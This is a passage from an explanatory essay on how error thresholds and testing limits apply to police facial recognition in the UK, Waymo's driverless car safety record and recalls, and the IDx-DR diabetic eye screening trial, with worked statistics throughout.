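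The list was much longer than a normal watchlist because false matches would otherwise have been too rare to study. Each extra image adds another chance of a false match, so when the rate is low, it grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Dividing the rate by 17.8 gives the expected rate for a list of 10,000 images, about the size the Metropolitan Police in London had used.

Based on the table, on a day with 30,000 passers-by, 10 of them wanted, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would find about one more wanted person and raise about 15 more false alerts. That is worthwhile only if missing a wanted person is at least roughly 17 times as bad as a false alert. People might accept that ratio for a murder suspect but not for someone who has missed a court date over a minor offence.

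Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible. According to the trade publication ID Tech Wire, 0.60 was already the software's default and the threshold the Metropolitan Police used. With looser settings for detecting faces, the software recognised 89% of people at 0.60, with an expected false alert rate of about one in 6,000 for a 10,000-image watchlist.

The recognition rate fell from 91% to 85% when the street was crowded. On the busiest day, it was 91% for taller people but 77% for those under 170 cm, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. The rate may also be lower with real watchlists, because police photographs may be years old, while those in the test were at most a day or two old.

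The evidence that the system treats ethnic groups equally at a threshold of 0.60 is weak. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance in false matches at that threshold, but only six people were falsely matched, and none of them was white. If everyone in the test had been equally likely to be falsely matched, there would have been about a 4% chance that none of the six would be white. At 0.56 the imbalance was clear. Black people made 29% of the walks but were 22 of the 33 people falsely matched.

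The finding of zero false matches at a threshold of 0.64 is also less certain than it looks. The upper limit of 0.004% holds only if the 4,000 walks were independent, but each person made about ten of them. Counting the 405 people instead of the walks would raise the limit roughly tenfold, to about 0.04%.

Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, objected that the test confirmed race and sex biases but presented settings as a way for police to mitigate them. A setting is a weak protection because someone can change it, as happened on the Police National Database the following year.

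### The test of the Police National Database

The database holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody, and forces across the UK run about 25,000 face searches on it each month. Cognitec supplies the search software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software on photographs from the 2022 study, with a reference set of about 180,000 images.

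The reference set included the right person in 3,513 searches, and with no threshold the software ranked that person first in all but three of them. The laboratory left the right person out in another 3,914 searches, so any match above the threshold was false.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
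| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

On these photographs, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds the right person in 5.5 more of every 100 searches where they are present, and adds a false match in only 0.2 of every 100 where they are absent. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds the right person in only 0.5 more of every 100 searches where they are present, but adds a false match in another 10.4 of every 100 where they are absent.

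However, the test photographs were good, and the testers usually retook blurred ones, which police can't do with security camera images. Poor images tend to lower the right person's score, so a threshold that misses 3% of correct matches in the test could miss many more in practice.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell reporters which threshold the police use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that over 99% of searches at the police setting would find the right person, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the table. It also says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". At 0.80, these include searches for Black women who are not in the reference set, one in ten of which return a false match, compared with one in a thousand for white women.

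### How one rate hides unequal error

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false match rate was 2.7%, but the rate varied widely by race and sex. It was 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people is an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. A police force that checked only whether the overall rate was below 3%, or only whether it differed between men and women, would not find that Black women had the highest rate.

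The overall rate also changes with the mix of people, even if the rate for each group stays the same. White people made up less than half of the test group, but about 82% of the population of England and Wales. Weighting the three ethnic groups by their share of the population lowers the overall rate from 2.7% to about 0.7%. With this weighting, about 95% of the false matches would come from searches for Asian and Black people, who make up about 14% of the three groups combined.

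The gap between groups may be smaller in the real database than in the test, although false matches are probably more common for everyone. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnic group, and the test used about 30,000 images of each such group. If the database has the same demographic mix as recent arrests, it has about 190,000 pictures of Black women, roughly six times as many as the test, and 2.5 million of white women, roughly 84 times as many. If each extra picture is an independent chance of error, a search at 0.80 would return a false match for about half of Black women not in the database and about 8% of white women not in it. The ratio between the two rates would fall from nearly 100 to about six, but both rates would be far higher than in the test.

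The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. When it weighted its searches to match arrests, Black women were 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the wrong people ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches from each group, they were 37% of the wrong people ranked first. Even an unbiased algorithm would not remove differences in whom officers choose to search for. In South Wales, where officers can also photograph someone on a phone and search for a match, Bot Mutiny reports that ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers selected in 2025 and about 7% of the population.

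A higher threshold reduces false matches for every group, but the software may then miss people in some groups more often than in others. At a threshold of 0.90, it made no false matches in the test, but it found 99% of Asian men and only 83% of Black men. A false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion, while a miss can harm a victim by leaving the offender unidentified.

### The threshold that went up and came down

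The minister Sarah Jones confirmed in an answer to Parliament that the Home Office knew of a possible problem in March 2024, when the laboratory shared its draft findings (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the following month.

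This account of the reversal comes from Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which quoted the council's internal documents in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* mentions neither the increase nor the reversal, so the public record of them depends on the reporters' reading of those documents.

According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. It also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer searches a month would produce a possible lead. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights,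 and that wrong matches also waste police time.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because the figures include incorrect matches. Suppose the higher setting still found 92% of the people who were in the database, as a threshold of 0.90 did in the test. Then at most 15% of searches were for someone in the database, and about three-quarters of the results at the old setting contained only wrong people. If blurred images instead pushed most correct matches below the new threshold, many of the lost leads would have been good ones. The council could have distinguished these cases by following up a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed, but nothing in the reported documents suggests that it did.

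Responsibility for the setting was also divided. Jones said that the Home Office provided the system and police forces used it, and that forces had to assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had no chance to object while the threshold was changing. It learned of the bias only about a week before the test was published in December 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

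### Whether human review makes false matches acceptable

The Home Office's main defence of the lower threshold is that no decision depends on the algorithm alone. A trained operator reviews the suggested faces, an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms, and both must treat the result as intelligence that needs supporting evidence. A wrong suggestion that an operator rejects in a minute does little harm, whereas a missed suspect may commit another crime. On this argument, more false matches are acceptable in a retrospective search than with a live camera, where officers have to decide quickly.

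How well operator review works depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, as it does when people check an agent's work. The National Physical Laboratory left operator review out of its test, so the test did not measure this.

The operator and the officer are likely to miss some of the same wrong matches. People are often poor at matching photographs of strangers, and the software makes the task harder by selecting, from millions of faces, the ones that most resemble the person in the picture. A blurred image can cause errors by the software, the operator and the officer alike. Review also doesn't necessarily make error rates more equal between groups. If reviewers reject 95% of wrong matches for every group, far fewer innocent people come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups' error rates stays the same.

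Inspectors have since found that some of the promised checks did not happen. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine retrospective searches, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian's coverage, says some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some made too few other enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

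These findings show that human review sometimes fails, but not how often. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. These figures don't show how many of the matches were correct or how many wrong ones reviewers accepted.

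By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to Wilding and Boffey. This is some evidence that the checks work, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match. CaraComp also reports that police did not always log their searches. Without a log, an officer may be unable to trace a mistaken suspicion back to the software.

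When police use live cameras, stopping someone to check a match can itself cause harm. The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He was not arrested, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include him. He brought a legal case against the force.

Police could test how well operators review matches by mixing in searches for people known to be absent from the database and counting how often operators confirm a match. They could also show operators fewer faces. The right person almost always came first in both laboratory tests, and Mansfield suggested returning about ten candidates instead of 200. A shorter list would expose fewer innocent people to suspicion but would probably lose more correct matches when the image is poor.

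### A new algorithm and a planned law

The Home Office chose to replace the software. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the new algorithm, from the company Idemia, with the same collection of photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office said that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office was describing it as "without bias". The earlier wording is more accurate because the result depends on the setting. A force that lowered the threshold to get more leads could not assume that the result still held. The collection also includes only 111 Black people, so repeated tests on it are weaker evidence of performance on new faces than one might expect from the number of searches.

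The Home Office had expected the replacement to be in operation in 2026, but now says forces can start introducing it in 2027. Meanwhile, scrutiny of live cameras has increased. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

On November 4, 2026, the government announced plans for a specific law on police use of face matching. It would require police to use the technology proportionately and only where they believe wanted people could be present, which should also raise the share of correct live alerts. Police technologies would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog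 will take over and expand the work of existing regulators.

Some opponents would not accept any threshold because they object to surveillance itself, whatever the error rate. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, repeats the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate.

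For people who accept the technology in principle, it matters who controls the threshold after a test. In its announcement, the government gives no maximum false match rate and does not say whether a force would need permission to lower its threshold. It promises a legal code of practice, written in consultation with the watchdog. The code could require police to publish the threshold, test each group at that threshold and repeat the test before changing it.

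## Driverless cars and failures too rare to test for

A laboratory can measure false face matches by running a few thousand searches, but a developer can't measure how often a driverless car kills someone with so small a test, because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. One test car driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 420 years to cover the distance that human drivers cover per death.

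### The mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a car would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If the car drives n miles without a death, the rule of three's upper bound of 3/n has to come down to the human rate:

3/n = 1.09/100,000,000, so n ≈ 275 million miles

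The exact formula is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles that must be driven without a death, C is the confidence level, and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. That distance depends on the confidence level chosen. Carmakers sometimes use 50% for components, which would require only 64 million miles.

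The 275 million miles is a minimum. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 95% chance of at least one death over that distance, and so of failing the test. If there is one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer. The relative error in a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x, so an estimate good to within 20% needs 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. But showing that a much safer car beats human drivers takes fewer miles. A car with a death rate 80% below the human one would have about a 75% chance of driving 435 million miles with no more than one death, which would be enough to show that it is safer.

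Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove driverless cars are safe by test driving them before release, at least in terms of deaths and injuries, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever other methods they use.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is much stricter. US and European guidance applies it separately to each kind of system failure that could destroy an aircraft. Regulators reached the figure by a rough calculation. They started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, and assumed about 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. Aircraft systems therefore accounted for about one accident in ten million hours, and dividing that rate among 100 kinds of failure gives one in a billion for each.

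Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one per billion hours for software. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would require three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write two versions of a program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers would also need evidence that the failures are independent. If one failure in 100 is shared, the two versions fail together a thousand times as often. Engineers would have to observe about 300,000 failures to show that fewer than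 one in 100,000 is shared, which would take 30 billion hours of testing at one failure per 100,000 hours.

Aviation regulators mostly deal with failures too rare to test for by prescribing how developers write and check critical software. This requires a specification to check the software against, which the learned parts of a driverless car lack.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of who was at fault.

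| Crashes involving | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Reduction, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts and intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. For three crashes, the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own rates, gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8. The upper limit is 8.8 because an average of 8.8 crashes would still produce three or fewer 2.5% of the time. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, so even 8.8 would be a reduction of 85%. The intervals treat the human rate as known. Random error in that rate is small, because people drive billions of miles in these cities,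 but the intervals don't account for any bias in how it was estimated.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. The figures don't separate rear-end crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front from those in which another driver hit the Waymo.

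The record establishes very little about deaths. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so a total of one or two could easily be luck. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and combines deaths with serious injuries. The record includes at least one death, from January 2025, when a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another of the cars died. Waymo did nothing wrong, but a count that ignores fault has to include that death, as the count for human drivers would.

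### Objections to the comparison

The human figures come from police reports, which leave out many crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal government. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons aren't corrected this way. The serious-injury count has a different weakness, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

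The choice of roads matters more. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The cars stayed off freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures too, so the comparison is fair for city streets but can't be extended beyond them.

Within each city, Waymo weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This is reasonable, since crowded districts have more crashes, but the result depends heavily on the adjustment. The human injury rate it uses is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are close, at 0.67 and 0.56, so most of the difference between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 71% reduction in Phoenix comes from the human rates. The weighting doesn't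 account for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

Waymo's cars travel empty between passengers, so fewer people are inside to be injured in a crash. These empty trips can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. They also can't explain the fall in crashes where an airbag went off, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Crash statistics leave out some harm. The Verge Today describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. There was no collision, so no crash report was required.

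The most obvious objection to Waymo's results is that its own employees wrote the main papers behind the method, although journals reviewed them, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent analysis. Its researchers read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than for human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

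The reduction IIHS found was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, it did 4% worse than people. These figures include crashes without injuries and cover an earlier period, so they don't contradict Waymo's 90% figure for injuries in San Francisco, but they suggest that the size of the advantage there depends on the method. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

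### From ordinary crashes to deaths

Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner. Americans report about 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a car needs about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, to show that it is no worse than people. When the RAND study came out, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested using crashes as the practical measure (*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, mailing list message, 2016). He pointed out that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that the result holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

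Bishop's argument depends on the assumption that a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as a human driver's. If a driverless car had 80% fewer crashes than human drivers but each was six times as likely to be fatal, it would cause 20% more deaths while looking five times as safe by crash count. This could happen if the software avoided nearly all the common low-speed collisions but occasionally failed to detect an obstacle at full speed.

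Waymo's cars probably have a lower death rate than human drivers on the streets where they already drive. Their advantage is at least as large for serious injuries as for injuries in general, and they don't speed, drink or look at their phones, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can include only the hazards that somebody has thought to simulate, and in 2025 and 2026 the cars met several that exposed gaps.

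### The school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for such a bus and then drove on. The company's own monitoring detected this, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Michigan Public (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, which prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October. The Austin school district later sent NHTSA a list of 19 cases.

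The fault came from two parts of the software that had worked acceptably together until one changed. Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car to make room.

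Waymo's engineers found out in October why its cars were illegally passing school buses, and between November 5 and 17 the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles. Its safety board then looked at how often human drivers do the same, and still decided on a recall, which Waymo filed on December 10. The cars already had the new software, so the recall mainly put the fault on the public record. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone.

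Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin school district's complaint that five of its 19 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses came after a November 5 letter in which the company had reassured it about the updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated, but officials counted at least three after the installation was complete, according to The Washington Times (2025).

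One later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

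In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the correction was complete. The problem therefore continued, but it did not necessarily become more frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, a shorter period than the one after the correction, and nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars met in either period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, although a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

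### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, traffic backed up behind them, and residents posted videos. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

The software did have a rule to treat intersections with dead traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm what their sensors had detected, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that cars had to wait for answers.

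If 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer, about eight assistants can keep up. If a blackout makes every car send a request every five minutes, the service needs 100. A developer who tested one car at one dark intersection would have found nothing wrong, because an assistant would have answered at once.

Waymo announced an update that alerts its cars to wider power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation, and said it would improve its emergency procedures. It is hard to establish whether this works, because blackouts on that scale are rare and crash statistics don't include cars that stop and wait. Because the change makes cars ask an assistant for help less often, they will hold up less traffic but will sometimes go ahead when the assistant would have told them to wait.

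### Three thousand cars with one driver

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. Suppose 3,000 people each come across a stopped school bus on the same day, and each has a 1% chance of driving past it. About 30 will drive past, and nearly always between 20 and 40. Now suppose that 3,000 cars run the same program, and that one release in 100 has a fault that makes every car drive past. Averaged across releases, there are again 30 violations per day, but most releases produce none and the faulty one produces 3,000. Real faults are less uniform because the cars meet buses in different positions and traffic, but the recall report still gives the share of vehicles with the defect as 100%.

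Pan and colleagues describe the same problem in groups of AI agents. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so an engineer can't multiply their separate failure rates to find the chance that they all fail. Butler and Finelli's objection is similar, and it applies even more strongly to Waymo's cars because they don't have separately written programs.

Shared software also reduces what a large mileage can establish. A developer learns little more from ten cars driving the same quiet street than from one car driving it ten times. Additional miles help mainly when they expose the program to new situations, and a situation that never occurred in the 271 million miles is not reflected in the total, however dangerous it would have been.

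On April 20, 2026, a flood exposed a weakness of this kind. An empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and all software since March 2022, so the weakness was present during most of the miles used in Waymo's safety figures. Waymo had no permanent fix ready, so it stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to flood. The restriction applies until the software can handle such roads.

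The same uniformity makes repairs fast. Waymo applied the flood restrictions to the whole fleet on the day of the incident, and the school-bus correction reached every car within two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. With a single program, fewer kinds of error tend to last for years, but there tends to be more risk of one error appearing in every car at once. The time the operator takes to notice an error therefore becomes as important as how often the cars fail.

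### What old miles say about new software

A software update can introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed, as the August 2025 release did. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence about a system stops being valid when the system changes, and that developers should retest whatever parts a change affects. It can be hard to know which parts those are. In the August release, engineers had changed how the software predicts the movements of other road users, and the fault appeared in how the cars behaved around school buses.

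Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. It likens this to studies of automatic emergency braking that pool data from several manufacturers. The pooled miles can be used to measure the service's effect so far. To judge whether next month's software is safe, Waymo relies instead on simulation and other tests against criteria it sets before release.

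Discarding all the old evidence after each update would be too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. A new release can also build up its own record quickly. Between March and June 2026, Waymo's fleet drove roughly four million miles a week. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a release is no worse than people, and the fleet drives that far in under four weeks. The same test for deaths would take well over a year, by which time Waymo would have replaced the release many times.

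Waymo could also give a new release to a tenth of its cars first. If those cars had no more than two injury crashes in 1.7 million miles, or about a month of driving, Waymo could be 95% confident that their injury rate was below that of human drivers. But this test would not have caught the school-bus fault, which caused no crashes. Records of how the cars behaved, some from cameras on the buses, revealed that fault.

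### Which human driver

Waymo's published comparison is with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If those crashes account for 41% of deaths, and sober drivers cover nearly all the miles, the death rate excluding alcohol-related crashes is about 0.64 per 100 million miles. The distance a car must drive without a death then rises from 275 million miles to about 470 million.

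Drivers of newer cars are another, stricter group to compare against, because newer cars protect people better and help drivers avoid crashes. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the choice of comparison group made little difference on this measure.

Britain has chosen a higher standard than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law already uses almost the same words to define careless driving, so courts have long experience with them. But nobody has a crash rate for such drivers, because police don't record how many miles people drive carefully. Waymo mentions this difficulty with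 its own version of the idea, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the hazard. In practice, assessors would have to judge what a careful driver would have done in particular situations.

By that test, driving past a stopped school bus is a failure even if human drivers do it more often. Other cases are harder to judge. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive person would have hit the child at about 14. This is a good argument that the car reacted well, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly near a school. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

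An absolute ceiling would avoid arguments about which driver to match, but the aviation figure is far too strict to test in cars. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, human drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours. A limit of one per billion hours would be some 270 times as strict, and proving it would take about 75 billion miles without a death. A ceiling close to the human rate would be testable, but it would really be a comparison with human drivers expressed as a fixed number, and it wouldn't change as they became safer or more dangerous.

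### Deploying early or asking for more

The argument for accepting any improvement on the average driver is that people die while regulators wait. US crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013. If cars with a 10% lower death rate took over a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 330 deaths a year. A 2017 RAND study by Kalra and David Groves, which Waymo cites, modelled deploying cars 10% safer than the average driver against waiting years for cars 75% or 90% safer, and found that early deployment prevented more harm.

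One reason to demand more than a 10% advantage over human drivers is that it would take billions of miles to show that driverless cars cause 10% fewer deaths. A regulator who set the standard at 10% would therefore sometimes approve cars that were worse than people. A bad update could also spread through a whole fleet and, within a few weeks, do as much harm as a small advantage would prevent in several years. A large margin gives some protection against both problems.

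Driverless cars also change who is harmed. A drunk driver who switches to a robotaxi gains a great deal, while a child getting off a school bus gains less from the switch and bears the risk of a new kind of error without having chosen to. The average crash record can improve even as some group becomes worse off, so a regulator could require the cars to be at least as safe as human drivers for pedestrians, cyclists and children near schools, each measured separately. Waymo's cars already meet this standard for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, according to Waymo's figures.

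Public reaction is also a reason for caution about the worst failures. People may forgive a machine less readily than a person, and one shocking crash could lead to a ban that causes more deaths than a year's delay would have. This argument is speculative, though, and a regulator who gave it much weight would be letting people die of familiar causes to avoid bad publicity.

For Waymo on city streets, the dispute over a 10% margin is largely out of date. At its mid-2026 pace, the fleet covers about 200 million miles a year. If its crash rates hold, taking the cars off the road for a year would mean about 40 more crashes with serious injuries and perhaps two more deaths. This is a strong case for letting the service continue where it has a record, but a weaker one for sending the same software onto freeways or into snow, where the cars have driven too little for a comparison, or for giving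 every car a new release on the same day.

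## Medical image readers tested against targets fixed in advance

Many diseases are common enough that a few hundred patients can show how often medical software misses them, whereas fatal crashes are too rare for a carmaker to count before release. A developer can therefore set the required error rates before running the trial. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, went through such a trial in 2017. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the images.

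### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything, but fewer than half of people with diabetes get the eye exams doctors recommend. A clinic worker takes two photographs of each eye, and the IDx-DR software reports that it has found more than mild disease, that it has not, or that the pictures are too poor to judge. Anyone with more than mild disease should see an eye specialist.

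*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease, at ten US primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures, and three expert readers in Wisconsin decided by majority vote who had the disease. The software's maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

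| | Floor | Stated target | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who did not. The percentages in the table differ slightly from these counts because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the deliberate recruitment of people with poorly controlled diabetes.

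The formal test required the whole interval to lie above the floor. The paper also says that the system exceeded the higher targets. The estimates did, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is at least 85%. The trial would also have ruled out a sensitivity of 75% if the system had caught only 162 of the 198 people, or 82%.

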